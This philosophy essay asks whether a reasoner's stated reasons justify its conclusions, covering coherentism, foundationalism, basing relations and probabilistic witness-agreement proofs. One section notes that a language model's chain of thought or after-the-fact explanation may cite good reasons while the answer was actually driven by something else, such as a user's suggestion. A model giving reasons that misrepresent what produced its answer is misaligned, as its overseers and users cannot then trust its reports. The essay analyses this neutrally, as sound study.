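# Do a Reasoner's Stated Reasons Justify Its Conclusions? Coherentism, Grounds and Reported Reasoning

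## Beliefs, reasons and the regress of justification

A belief is epistemically justified when it is proper to hold as far as truth and knowledge are concerned. Philosophers have long treated justification as part of what separates knowing something from guessing it correctly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* describes a prominent account on which a belief is justified for a person only if that person has a good reason for holding it. People often give reasons for their beliefs, and AI systems now write out reasons for their answers. In either case, the reasons may support the conclusion well without having played any part in producing it, which raises the question of whether they still justify it.

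A doctor sees a patient who complains of tiredness. Before any test, she feels sure that the patient has an underactive thyroid, but this is a hunch and she could not say why she believes it. The diagnosis is right. A later blood test shows a high level of thyroid-stimulating hormone and a low level of thyroid hormone, the usual signs of the disease. When a colleague asks how she knows, she cites the test. But suppose that the results had no effect on her belief. She was already certain, and she would still be certain if the laboratory had lost the sample.

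The reasons she cites are good ones, since a colleague who knew only the blood results could reach the same diagnosis from them. But they did not produce her belief. Whether her belief is justified is a harder question, and much of what follows depends on it. The blood results are her *stated reason*, the reason she gives for her conclusion. The hunch is her *operative ground*, meaning whatever in fact produced the belief or now sustains it. In a more ordinary consultation, the two would be the same.

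The diagnosis can be correct without being justified, since a true belief can come from a coin toss. A justified belief can also be false. Physicists of the late 1700s, for example, had excellent reasons to accept Newton's physics. Usefulness doesn't provide the justification needed for knowledge either. In *The Raft and the Pyramid*, Sosa imagines a seriously ill person whose belief in recovery will contribute to recovery. This gives the patient a practical reason to believe, but only epistemic reasons, such as lab results and a doctor's prognosis, bear on whether the patient knows.

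### Having a reason and believing for that reason

Epistemologists standardly describe the doctor's position using the distinction between propositional and doxastic justification. Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, trace it to Roderick Firth, who introduced it in 1978 under slightly different names. A person has *propositional justification* for a claim when she has sufficient epistemic reasons to believe it, whether or not she does. She has *doxastic justification* when she also believes the claim and her belief is connected to those reasons in the right way. Someone who has excellent reasons for a claim but believes it on a whim has only propositional justification. Most epistemologists take the connection to be the *basing relation*, which holds between a belief and a reason for which the person holds it, but they disagree about what that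 relation consists in.

Turri's *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* illustrates the difference with two jurors. Both have followed a murder trial closely and have good evidence that the defendant is guilty. Miss Knowit believes he is guilty because of the evidence, while Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. Both are right, but only Miss Knowit knows that he is guilty. Miss Not's case is very similar to the doctor's. On what Turri calls the orthodox view, the blood results give the doctor propositional justification for her diagnosis, but they do not make her belief doxastically justified, because it is not based on them.

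Turri thinks the orthodox view is incomplete because a person can believe something for good reasons and still use those reasons badly. Another of his jurors, Miss Improper, knows that the defendant had a motive, had threatened the victim, was seen at the scene and left fingerprints on the weapon. She concludes from these facts that he is guilty, but only because she thinks the tea leaves show that such facts make guilt likely. Her belief is based on the right evidence but still seems unjustified. If so, the doctor must not only base her diagnosis on the blood results but also see, or at least respond competently to, how those results bear on it.

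The verdict on the doctor also depends on what sort of hunch she had. A hunch can come from long experience that she cannot put into words. The review *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* reports that radiologists detected abnormalities in medical images with around 70% accuracy in 200 milliseconds, which leaves no time for deliberate argument. Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*, pooled four studies of family doctors and found that the odds of a cancer diagnosis were about four times as high when the doctor had recorded a gut feeling. Of 3,155 patients with a recorded gut feeling, 199 turned out to have cancer, compared with 249 of 14,265 without one. Some of the gap may come from extra testing, because doctors are far more likely to investigate patients who worry them. Still,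 a hunch of this kind may be worth something as a ground, and a philosopher who ties justification to reliability could say that it justifies the doctor's belief, but it would not follow that the blood results justify that belief.

Doctors do behave somewhat like the one in the example. Friedemann Smith, Kristensen and colleagues (2021), in *GPs’ use of gut feelings when assessing cancer risk*, interviewed 19 family doctors in Oxfordshire, where a cancer referral scheme accepts gut feeling as a criterion. The doctors described asking further questions, ordering more tests and searching the referral guidelines for criteria the patient could meet, partly so that specialists would take the referral seriously. One said she would never write "I've got a gut feeling" on a referral letter. However, these doctors only suspected serious illness and had not settled on a diagnosis. The tests could still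 change their minds, so the evidence they gathered did more than make an existing conclusion look justified.

The basis of a belief can also change over time. BonJour (1978), in *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, points out that a belief someone first reached by wishful thinking may later survive solely because the person now sees good grounds for it. If the doctor's hunch faded and she came to hold her belief because of the blood results, they would be an operative ground as well as a stated reason. The original case rules this out by stipulation, but in real cases it is often unclear whether it has happened.

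### Reasons need reasons

Suppose now that the doctor's belief does rest on the blood results. They can support the diagnosis only if she is justified in trusting them. She may trust them because she believes the laboratory has been accurate in the past, and she may believe that because she remembers earlier reports that later events confirmed. But then she needs a reason to trust her memory. Each answer introduces another belief, which needs its own justification because a mere guess cannot justify anything. It therefore seems that justification can never get started. This is the *regress problem*.

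The doctor does not have to go through these steps. BonJour requires only that the inference be available to her if someone challenges the belief, and that its availability ultimately be her reason for holding it. The regress concerns what justification depends on, not a series of steps in time, so she cannot escape it by pointing out that she never went through the argument.

Aristotle discusses the regress problem in *Posterior Analytics*, where he describes thinkers who concluded from it that there is no understanding at all, and others who held that everything can be demonstrated. BonJour sets out four ways the chain of reasons might go: it might stop at an unjustified belief, continue without end, return to a belief that has already appeared in it, or reach a belief that is justified, but not by inference from other beliefs. A sceptic about justification holds that none of these outcomes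 can justify a belief, and so no belief is justified.

Hardly anyone defends ending the regress with an unjustified belief. Hasan, in *The Structure of Justification*, calls this "garbage foundationalism" and gives the example of a man over six feet tall who believes, for no reason, that aliens have abducted every human over six feet. He can validly infer that aliens have abducted him, but his conclusion has no justification because nothing supports the premise.

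A few philosophers, known as infinitists, defend the endless chain. The usual objection is that no human holds infinitely many beliefs. Infinitists reply that the supporting beliefs need only be available. Most people have never considered whether bananas are carburetors, for example, but are already disposed to deny it. Sosa adds that the objection needs to show that an endless chain is impossible in principle, and a limit on human minds would not show that. Hasan presses an objection that is harder to answer. If one unsupported belief gives no reason to think its consequences true, it is difficult to see how lengthening the series, even to infinity, would supply one.

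*Foundationalism* is the view that some beliefs, called basic beliefs, are justified without support from other beliefs, and that all other justified beliefs rest on them. Aristotle argued that the regress must end in truths that have no demonstration. Descartes wanted basic beliefs to be beyond doubt, but Sosa objects that there are too few such beliefs to support what people ordinarily take themselves to know. Most later foundationalists accept that a basic belief may be fallible, and require only that it have enough justification of its own to help justify others. On such a view, the doctor's chain might end with her belief that there is a certain figure on a screen, which is supported by her visual experience and not by another belief.

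The regress argument supports foundationalism by eliminating the alternatives, so it is only as strong as the case against them. Foundationalists therefore also appeal to examples. Hasan quotes one from James Pryor, in which a person with a headache is justified in believing that she has one, and it is hard to name any other belief on which that justification depends. Critics pose a dilemma about the experiences that are supposed to justify such beliefs. If an experience represents the world as being a certain way, it could be mistaken and seems to need support itself. If it represents nothing, it is unclear how it could support one belief over another. Sosa finds neither half decisive. He sees no reason why a foundation must be infallible, or why the visual experience that produces a belief that something red is nearby could not partly justify that belief.

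### Why most coherentists reject the circle

*Coherentism* is the view that beliefs are justified by how they fit together with other beliefs, and that none of them has to serve as a foundation. Sosa contrasts the foundationalist's pyramid with an image that coherentists take from Otto Neurath, in which knowledge is a raft afloat whose crew can replace any plank while standing on others. Coherence in this sense is mutual support, which requires more than consistency. The beliefs that 5 + 7 = 12 and that apples grow on trees are consistent, but neither supports the other.

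A chain of reasons that runs in a circle does not justify the beliefs in it. Suppose the doctor trusts this blood test because it agrees with her diagnosis, and trusts the diagnosis because of the blood test. Neither belief gains any support from this. If a colleague asks her to defend the test, she cannot use the diagnosis, because it is also in doubt. BonJour argues that each belief in the circle would have to be justified before it could be justified. A larger circle would have the same fault, though it would be harder to notice. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* remarks that defenders of the circular view are very hard to find, and *Lecture 17* (2025), a handout from an epistemology course, likewise reports that almost all coherentists have held a different view.

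Coherentism rejects the assumption, on which the regress depends, that justification passes in a line from one belief to the next. BonJour noted in 1978 that nobody had worked out a non-linear alternative in detail, and he offered one in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). On his account, justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, which is justified if it is coherent enough. A single belief is justified derivatively, as a member of the system. No belief needs to get its justification from an earlier one, so the regress does not begin.

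Hauptli (2013), in *Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5*, sets out the account in four stages. First, the particular belief can be inferred from other particular beliefs. Second, the overall system of empirical beliefs is coherent. Third, the overall system is therefore justified. Fourth, the particular belief is justified because it belongs to that system. BonJour could also explain why justification looks linear in daily life. When the colleague questions the diagnosis, the doctor cites the blood test, and the exchange ends when the colleague accepts it. At this local level, the blood test works much like a basic belief. The answer has to appeal to the mutual support among the doctor's beliefs only when someone asks about those beliefs as a whole.

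Belonging to a coherent system is not quite enough to justify a belief; the belief must also cohere with the rest of the system. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* points out that a system might be highly coherent except for one belief that does not fit, and that this belief should not gain justification from the others. The doctor's diagnosis easily meets this condition, since it fits the symptoms, the blood results and everything she knows about the thyroid. But none of the four stages mentions what produced her belief. She could have reached the diagnosis from the blood results or from the hunch, and the system would be equally coherent. BonJour's 1978 remark that the available inference must also be the person's reason for holding the belief therefore adds a further requirement. Whether coherentism can meet it is a serious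 question for the theory.

### How a language model writes reasons and answers

The doctor's case has a counterpart in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Developers first adjust these numbers so that the model predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a vast collection of writing. Further training then rewards responses that people prefer or that pass some automatic check. To produce a reply, the model computes a probability for every token it could write next. A program picks one, usually a likely one, and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The same procedure produces both the model's answers and the reasons it gives for them.

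A *chain of thought* is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. The model computes each token from the text before it, so the chain of thought is one of the inputs to the answer and can help produce it. For example, a model multiplying two long numbers can write out the partial products and then add them. But the chain of thought may still have little influence on the answer. The model does a great deal of arithmetic for each token that it never writes out, and this may have largely determined the answer before the written reasoning begins.

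An *after-the-fact explanation* is an account that a model gives after answering, for example when a user asks why it gave that answer. The model writes the explanation from the conversation so far, including its own answer. The explanation cannot have produced the answer, but it may still correctly describe what did, just as the doctor could have told her colleague that she had a hunch. Researchers use *faithfulness* to mean how accurately stated reasoning describes what produced an answer, whether the reasoning was written before or after the answer.

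Suppose a user gives a model the tired patient's blood results and adds that the cause is surely the thyroid. The model answers that the patient has an underactive thyroid and cites the blood results. Philosophers dispute whether a model believes anything, but the questions raised about the doctor's belief also apply to the model's answer. The cited reasons are good, but the operative ground may have been the results, the user's remark, or both. A reader cannot tell which just from how well the reasons support the answer.

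## What coherence is, and whether it can justify a belief

Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by fitting together, so they have to explain what fitting together is. Worsnip, in *Coherence*, finds a "bewildering variety" of uses of the word "coherence" in philosophy. Coherentists use it to mean mutual support. In probability theory, a person's degrees of belief are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability, for example by giving a claim and its denial probabilities that add up to 1. Even unrelated beliefs can obey those axioms. Risberg and Fogal (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, object that much recent work on rationality treats attitudes as coherent whenever they are not incoherent, and so misses the difference between attitudes that fit together and unrelated ones.

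### Five accounts of coherence

In 1934, A. C. Ewing defined a set of beliefs as coherent if it is consistent and each belief follows logically from the others taken together. The set containing A, B and "A and B" meets this strict definition, but hardly any ordinary set does. The doctor believes that her patient is tired, has a high level of thyroid-stimulating hormone, and has an underactive thyroid. These three beliefs fit together well, but a tired patient with a high hormone level might have some other disease, so the diagnosis does not follow logically from the other two.

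C. I. Lewis replaced logical consequence with probability in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946). He called a set of statements "congruent" if each of them is more probable given all the rest than it is on its own. Writing P(X | Y) for the probability of X given Y, the condition is:

P(A | all the other statements) > P(A), for every statement A in the set.

The doctor's three beliefs pass this test, but so do some sets that are plainly not coherent. In *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, Olsson (2002) imagines a town where all and only the students like to party, all and only the people in their eighties watch birds, and very few people are both students and in their eighties. After a murder, someone believes that the suspect is a student, likes to party, is in their eighties and watches birds. Each of these beliefs is certain given the other three, so the set is congruent.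 Yet a student who likes to party is very unlikely to be in their eighties and watch birds.

BonJour thought that coherence had several aspects, and in 1985 he listed five criteria for a system of beliefs:

1. It is coherent only if it is logically consistent.
2. It is coherent in proportion to its probabilistic consistency. Someone who believes that rain is 90% likely and that a dry day is 30% likely falls short here.
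3. Inferential connections between its beliefs make it more coherent, in proportion to their number and strength.
4. It is less coherent to the extent that it splits into subsystems with few inferential connections between them.
5. It is less coherent in proportion to the unexplained anomalies it contains.

BonJour said little about how to combine these criteria. If one system has more connections and another has fewer anomalies, the list does not settle which is more coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the third criterion, read literally, favours large systems simply because they have room for more connections, and suggests dividing the number of connections by the number of beliefs. Berker, in *Coherentism via Graphs*, thinks that neither weighted lists nor probabilities can capture coherence on their own, and looks instead at the pattern of support. Counting connections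 does not distinguish two beliefs that support a third jointly, as P and "if P then Q" support Q, from two that each support it alone, as P and Q each support "P or Q".

According to Keith Lehrer, a claim coheres with what a person accepts if she can use what she accepts to answer every objection a critic might raise. A critic might tell someone who sees a tree that she is hallucinating, or that she could not tell whether she was. Likewise, the doctor would need to answer the objections that the laboratory switched two samples and that she cannot read a hormone test. Lehrer denied that coherence in this sense is a feature of the whole system. But if a belief can fit into the system without making the system more coherent, it is hard to see what fitting into it consists in.

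Paul Thagard treats coherence as a problem of satisfying constraints. If one claim explains another, there is a positive constraint between them, which a person satisfies by accepting both or rejecting both. If two claims conflict, there is a negative constraint, which she satisfies by accepting one and rejecting the other. The aim is to choose which claims to accept and which to reject so as to satisfy as many constraints as possible.

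Suppose the doctor also considers untreated diabetes, and a test shows normal blood sugar. An underactive thyroid would explain the tiredness and the hormone result. Diabetes would explain the tiredness but conflicts with the blood sugar result, and the two diagnoses compete. That makes three positive constraints and two negative ones. If the doctor accepts all three observations and the thyroid diagnosis, and rejects diabetes, she satisfies four of the five. If she accepts diabetes instead of the thyroid diagnosis, she satisfies two. But she could also satisfy four by accepting diabetes and the tiredness while rejecting the thyroid diagnosis and both laboratory results. Thagard breaks this tie with a further principle, data priority, which gives reports of observation some acceptability of their own.

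### Two measures

To ask whether more coherent beliefs are more likely to be true, philosophers need a measure of coherence that comes in degrees. David Glass and Olsson proposed *relative overlap*:

overlap(A, B) = P(A and B) / P(A or B)

This is 0 if A and B cannot both be true, and 1 if neither can be true without the other. Tomoji Shogenji's measure compares the probability that both claims are true with what it would be if they were unrelated:

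Shogenji(A, B) = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

A value of 1 means that neither claim bears on the other. Above 1, each makes the other more probable.

Suppose one of ten people committed a robbery, and each is equally likely to have done it. One witness says it was Steve, Martin or David, and another says it was Steve, John or James. Each report has a probability of 0.3. Both are true only if Steve did it, which has a probability of 0.1. At least one is true if any of the five people named did it, which has a probability of 0.5. The overlap is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and Shogenji's measure is 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 1.1. The table compares this pair with two pairs of witnesses who agree completely.

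| First report | Second report | Probability that both are true | Overlap | Shogenji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steve | Steve | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Steve, Martin or David | Steve, Martin or David | 0.3 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Steve, Martin or David | Steve, John or James | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The probability that both reports are true is not a good measure of coherence, since it is the same in the first and last rows. Overlap is 1 in both of the first two rows because the witnesses agree completely, but Shogenji's measure is higher when both witnesses name Steve, because agreement on one person out of ten is more surprising. Olsson has suggested that overlap measures how much reports agree and that Shogenji's measure reflects how striking their agreement is.

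Both measures give awkward results. The claims that 5 + 7 = 12 and that apples grow on trees are almost certain, so their overlap is close to 1 although neither supports the other. Shogenji's measure is also about 1 for these claims, but 1 is its neutral value. The murder story is a problem for Shogenji's measure. If a tenth of the town are students, a tenth are in their eighties and one person in a thousand is both, the four beliefs have an overlap of only 0.005. Shogenji's measure, extended to four claims by dividing their joint probability by the product of their individual probabilities, gives them 10, the same as for two witnesses who both name Steve. Philosophers have proposed many other measures but haven't agreed on one.

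### Coherent systems that are out of touch with the world

A novel can be highly coherent without being true. According to the *isolation objection*, a system of beliefs could likewise be perfectly coherent whatever the world outside it was like, because coherence is a relation among beliefs. The *alternative systems objection* adds that for any coherent system there are others that are equally coherent and incompatible with it. The doctor who rejects both laboratory results to keep her diagnosis of diabetes satisfies as many constraints as the doctor who accepts them. If coherence were enough to justify a belief, both diagnoses would be justified.

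A coherentist might answer that a belief can be justified without being likely to be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* doubts that this helps. If someone knows that many incompatible systems of beliefs are as coherent as her own, then even from her own point of view, coherence seems to give her no reason to prefer hers.

Most influential coherentists have responded by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience, as Thagard does with data priority. Lewis applied his notion of congruence to "supposed facts asserted", such as what a person seems to remember. Nicholas Rescher started from "truth-candidates", claims that have something in their favour, and chose the most plausible of the largest consistent sets they form. BonJour appealed to beliefs that arise spontaneously, without inference, and required a coherent system to include grounds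 for trusting many of them. Lehrer pointed out that people have beliefs about when they are reliable. If those beliefs are true, what a person believes under the right conditions will tend to be true, and if they are false, her justification is defeated. Howard-Snyder's *Response to "Beliefs Are Justified by Coherence"* describes a more recent version by Kevin McCain and Ted Poston, in which the set that has to be coherent includes the contents of a person's experiences as well as the contents of her beliefs.

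If observation has this role, the doctor can no longer simply drop the laboratory results. But the coherentist then has to say whether observational beliefs have any credibility apart from their coherence with other beliefs. If they do, the theory looks like *weak foundationalism*, the view that some beliefs have a little justification of their own, though too little for knowledge, and that coherence increases it. If they don't, coherence has to produce justification from beliefs that have none of their own.

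### Lewis, BonJour and the witnesses

Lewis and BonJour disagreed about whether coherence can justify a belief. Lewis imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report might do little to confirm the story, but together they could make it highly probable, because witnesses who were not telling the truth would be very unlikely to tell the same falsehood. He compared this to repeatedly drawing one marble from a very large number and getting the only white one each time. However, Lewis insisted that each report must carry some weight by itself. He thought that if memories had no initial presumption of truth, no amount of agreement among them would make them credible.

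BonJour replied that Lewis's own example proved the opposite, and that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". As long as the witnesses were independent, enough agreement would leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if they were all habitual liars. He thought the same was true of spontaneous beliefs.

Michael Huemer argued in 1997 that BonJour's claim conflicts with probability theory, and Olsson generalised the argument in 2002. Let A be the claim at issue, E1 the fact that the first witness reports A, and E2 the fact that the second witness does. Assume A is neither certainly true nor certainly false. The proof needs two conditions.

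*Conditional independence.* Given whether A is true, the first report makes no difference to the probability of the second:

P(E2 | E1, A) = P(E2 | A) and P(E2 | E1, not-A) = P(E2 | not-A).

*No individual credibility.* Neither report by itself changes the probability of A:

P(A | E1) = P(A) and P(A | E2) = P(A).

Reports can be conditionally independent even if one makes the other more likely. Poston (2021) gives an example in *Coherence & Confirmation*. If his son reports a leak in the bathroom, his daughter is more likely to report one too, but only because there is probably a leak. The condition excludes cases where one witness copies the other.

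The proof is easiest to follow in terms of odds, the probability that A is true divided by the probability that it is false. By Bayes's theorem, the first report multiplies the odds on A by the *likelihood ratio* P(E1 | A) / P(E1 | not-A), which is how many times more probable the report is if A is true than if A is false. Since the report alone leaves the probability of A unchanged, this ratio must be 1. The first witness is therefore equally likely to report A whether A is true or false, and the same goes for the second. By conditional independence, the two reports together multiply the odds by the product of their separate ratios. That product is 1 × 1 = 1, so P(A | E1, E2) = P(A) even though the witnesses agree.

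Suppose that A starts at 0.5 and that each witness reports A with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. After one report, the probability of A is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67,

and after two it is

(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.80.

Each report doubles the odds, so ten agreeing witnesses would put them at 1,024 to 1. Now suppose that each witness reports A with probability 0.8 whether or not it is true. The probability of A then stays at 0.5 however many witnesses report it, even though the contents of their reports are just as coherent as in the first case.

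If witnesses' reports are unrelated to the facts, they are no more likely to agree on a true story than on an equally specific false one. BonJour's intuition is still tempting because agreement among random witnesses would be a remarkable coincidence.

### What the proof leaves open

William Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* (2010), by contrast, interprets BonJour as holding that a witness has no credibility if her claim has a probability of exactly 0.5 given her report, and negative credibility if the probability is lower. Such a report can still be valuable. van Cleve, in *Why Coherence Is not Enough*, considers the last digit of a glimpsed number plate, which a guess has a 0.1 chance of getting right. If two witnesses who are each right only three times in ten independently report the same digit, and their errors are spread evenly over the other nine, that digit is correct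 with probability 0.62. BonJour was therefore right that witnesses do not have to be right more often than wrong, but they do have to be better than chance. If each is right only one time in ten, their agreement leaves the probability at 0.1.

Roche also argues that coherentists can accept individual credibility in the sense that the proof uses. They deny that a belief can be justified without support from other beliefs, but they need not deny that a person's having the belief makes it more likely to be true. He adapts an example of BonJour's in which Norman has a reliable power of clairvoyance, through which he comes to believe that the President is in New York, but has no reason to think he has this power. Someone who knew about the power could treat Norman's belief as good evidence of where the President is, but a coherentist would say that the belief is unjustified. Coherentism is therefore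 compatible with the proof, but coherence can only strengthen a connection with the truth that already exists, which is close to what Lewis said about probability.

Huemer later withdrew his objection. Huemer (2011), in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, argues that conditional independence is stronger than coherentists need. They can require only that, once the first witness has reported A, the second is more likely to agree if A is true than if it is false:

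P(E2 | E1, A) > P(E2 | E1, not-A).

If this condition replaces conditional independence and the other condition stays, agreement can raise the probability of A. But then the silence of both witnesses must also raise it, which is absurd. Huemer therefore changes the other condition too. He proposes that a witness lacks individual credibility if her report does not change the probability of A when the other witness does not back it up, so that P(A | E1, not-E2) = P(A), and likewise with the witnesses reversed.

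These conditions can hold together while agreement raises the probability of A. Suppose A starts at 0.5. If A is true, both witnesses report it with probability 0.4, only the first with probability 0.2, only the second with probability 0.2, and neither with probability 0.2. If A is false, the figures are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, in the same order. A report that the other witness does not back up leaves A at 0.5, while two reports raise it to 0.67. However, someone who has heard the first witness report A and does not yet know what the second will say should put A at 0.6. In general, if A becomes more probable when the second witness agrees and stays the same when she does not, the first report must already have raised it, averaging over what the second might say. Huemer's witnesses therefore still have individual credibility in the original sense. But he shows that this credibility can depend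 entirely on the prospect of agreement, which is a more coherentist picture than Lewis's.

Duddy (2014) argues in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* that the proof also doesn't apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. Real witnesses usually report more than one yes-or-no claim, so this exception may cover many ordinary cases.

Poston accepts the proof but thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from it. He once saw an odd shadow in his young son's bedroom at night. A day later the boy said something like "snake", and a few days after that his daughter said "Oh, it's a snake" while they were playing. None of these events alone had any effect on him, since his children often pretended to see animals. Together they led him to search the room, where he found a snake. In Poston's view, noticing that the reports fitted together changed whether each one counted as evidence.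 The proof shows that if reports are worthless individually, they are also worthless together under the same set of probabilities. But a person's probabilities may change when she sees that the reports cohere.

It is hard to explain why such a change would be rational. Poston compares it to the case of someone who assumes that a coin is fair. After 723 heads in 1,000 tosses she should reconsider, but if she was completely certain that the coin was fair, ordinary Bayesian updating cannot lead her to doubt it. He suggests that people should update from their underlying evidential standards instead of their current probabilities. But if those standards always allowed that the coin might be biased, or that the children might be truthful, each toss or report already provided a little support by those standards. Poston may well be right about how people come to notice evidence, but it is less clear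 that he has found a case where coherence creates support from nothing.

In *Explanatory Coherence and the Impossibility of Confirmation by Coherence* (2021), Poston replaces the probabilistic framework with ECHO, Thagard's model of explanatory coherence. He finds that ECHO naturally represents the value of several independent reports. This could mean that the proof applies to only one conception of coherence. A coherentist who relies on ECHO still has to explain why beliefs that score well in it are likely to be true.

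Van Cleve raises a problem that would remain even if BonJour were right about witnesses. Agreement among witnesses is impressive only if they did testify. If the trial were a dream, their matching stories would count for little. Similarly, coherence among a person's memories and perceptions can help her only if she really has them. Van Cleve concludes that either she knows that she has them without relying on coherence, which concedes something to foundationalism, or merely having them helps to justify her beliefs, whether or not she knows that she has them.

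### Whether more coherence means more truth

The two-witness proof does not refute Lewis's weaker claim that coherence can increase credibility that reports already have. But Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of coherence guarantees that more coherent reports are more likely to be true, even if the witnesses are independent, somewhat reliable and otherwise alike. They found two sets of three reports such that the first set is more likely to be true if the witnesses have low reliability and the second is more likely if they have high reliability. A measure that depends only on the contents of the reports ranks the sets the same way in both cases, so it will sometimes be wrong. Olsson proved a similar result in 2005 by a different method.

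These impossibility results exclude a general rule, but coherence may still be a useful sign of truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, computer simulations by Staffan Angere suggest that, on almost all the established measures, greater coherence usually goes with greater probability. *Why Coherence Matters* (Hartmann and Trpin 2023) proposes a new measure that tracks the truth better than its rivals, and argues that coherence is probably the best available guide when more direct evidence is lacking.

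Huemer questions the assumption that coherence depends only on the content of the reports. If two witnesses independently assert A, their agreement may be evidence for A. One witness asserting A twice produces reports with the same content, but the repetition gives no further reason to believe A. Coherentists can therefore either deny that the repeated assertion is a case of coherence or accept that coherence does not always add justification.

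### One reasoner who gives a conclusion and a reason

A person who states a conclusion and then a reason for it has said two different things, but they are not independent in the way that two witnesses' reports can be. Lewis thought it absurd that unreliable reporters could serve the truth if they "fudged their stories into agreement". A single reasoner can easily do something similar, since she knows her conclusion when she looks for a reason.

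The two-witness calculation still applies with a small change. Let A be the claim that the patient has an underactive thyroid, and let it start at 0.5. Suppose that the doctor would announce this diagnosis with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. Her announcement raises the probability to 0.67, as the first witness's report did. Let E2 now be the fact that she goes on to give a reason that supports the diagnosis. What this adds depends on the ratio

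P(E2 | E1, A) / P(E2 | E1, not-A).

If she would have produced a supporting reason whether or not her diagnosis was true, both probabilities are 1, their ratio is 1, and the probability of the diagnosis stays at 0.67. It also stays there if she produces a reason nine times in ten regardless of the truth. If she produces one with probability 0.9 when she is right and 0.6 when she is wrong, the odds rise from 2 to 1 to 3 to 1, and the probability rises to 0.75. For the probability to reach 0.80, as it would with a second independent witness, she would have to be twice as likely to produce a reason when she is right as when she is wrong. The diagnosis and the reason may fit together equally well in all these cases. Similarly, agreement among several answers from one language model raises their probability only to the extent that such agreement is more likely when the answers are true than when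 they are false.

This calculation uses only the fact that the doctor gave a reason and ignores what the reason was. If she cites a high level of thyroid-stimulating hormone, a colleague can look up the result and learn a fact about the patient's blood. Suppose that such a result occurs in 90% of tired patients with an underactive thyroid and 5% of those without one, and that the test and the doctor's hunch go wrong for unrelated reasons. The result then multiplies the odds of an underactive thyroid by 18, which raises the probability from 0.67 to 0.97, and it would do so even if the doctor had never looked at it. A colleague who has to take her word for the result must again ask how likely she would have been to cite it if the patient did not have the disease.

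## Beliefs that arise without inference but need other beliefs to be justified

When the doctor opens her patient's blood results, she sees that the screen shows a high level of thyroid-stimulating hormone. She does not infer this from her other beliefs. Yet if she knew that eye drops had blurred her sight, she would have reason to doubt what she seemed to read. Someone might conclude that even this belief depends on others for its justification, such as her belief that she can read small print at that distance. A coherentist can say so without claiming that she inferred anything, because what justifies a belief is a separate question from how it arose.

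### Two senses of "direct"

A belief is *psychologically direct* if the person does not infer it from other beliefs. It is *epistemically direct* if its justification does not depend on other beliefs, and *epistemically indirect* if it does. The usual vocabulary makes it easy to move from "she did not infer it" to "it needs no support from her other beliefs". For example, Howard-Snyder (2012), in *Foundationalism*, lists "directly", "immediately" and "noninferentially" justified as names for the same status. A belief can be direct or indirect in each sense, so there are four possible combinations.

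| | Epistemically direct | Epistemically indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologically direct | Someone with a headache believes that she has one | A cardiologist glances at a heart tracing and sees an irregular rhythm |
| Psychologically indirect | A logic student derives a truth that she could have seen to be true at once | The doctor infers a thyroid disease from the blood results |

Only the inferred diagnosis uncontroversially needs other beliefs to be justified. The cardiologist does not infer that the rhythm is irregular, but her belief is plausibly justified only because she has grounds to trust her eye for such tracings. A philosopher who ties justification to reliability would say that a reliable eye is enough.

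Anyone who understands the claim "If some dogs are pets, then some pets are dogs" can see that it is true. Suppose a logic student distrusts whatever looks obvious and accepts the claim only because she has derived it from axioms. She has propositional justification for the claim that depends on no other belief. But her belief is based on the derivation, so it may not be doxastically justified if the derivation contains a mistake.

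Foundationalists usually group ordinary perceptual beliefs with the headache example, while coherentists can group them with the heart tracing example. Both groupings assume that perception doesn't involve inference, which is open to question. Robert Audi, a foundationalist, holds that perception involves psychological processing but that none of it is inference. Jenkin examines this view critically in a discussion of Audi's book *Seeing, Knowing, and Doing*.

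### Audi's wedge

Audi worked out the coherentist's position, although he rejects it. In a 1993 essay he called it the "wedge strategy", as Mattey explains in *The Role of Coherence in Foundationalism*, a set of lecture notes on the essay. The coherentist separates a belief's psychological grounds from its epistemic grounds.

In Audi's example, a father hears music and concludes that his daughter is home. He infers this from his belief that music is playing, but he does not infer that belief, because he simply hears the music. A foundationalist says that the chain of reasons ends there and that hearing the music justifies the belief that it is playing. A coherentist can agree about how the two beliefs arose and still deny that hearing the music is enough to justify that belief.

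Suppose someone asks the father whether the sound might come from the house next door. He could answer that it is too clear, that the neighbours are away, and that his hearing is good. He used none of these as premises when he came to believe that music was playing in the house. On the coherentist view, they still help to justify that belief because it fits into a pattern with them.

Audi states the position himself in the chapter *Architecture of Knowledge* of his textbook *Epistemology* (1997). The coherentist adds a fifth possibility to the usual four ways a chain of reasons might go. In the fifth, the chain ends with a belief that is "psychologically direct, yet epistemically indirect". Audi's example is his belief that the trees outside are swaying. He forms it by sight, without inferring it from a premise, but a coherentist can say that it counts as knowledge only because it coheres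 with his other beliefs.

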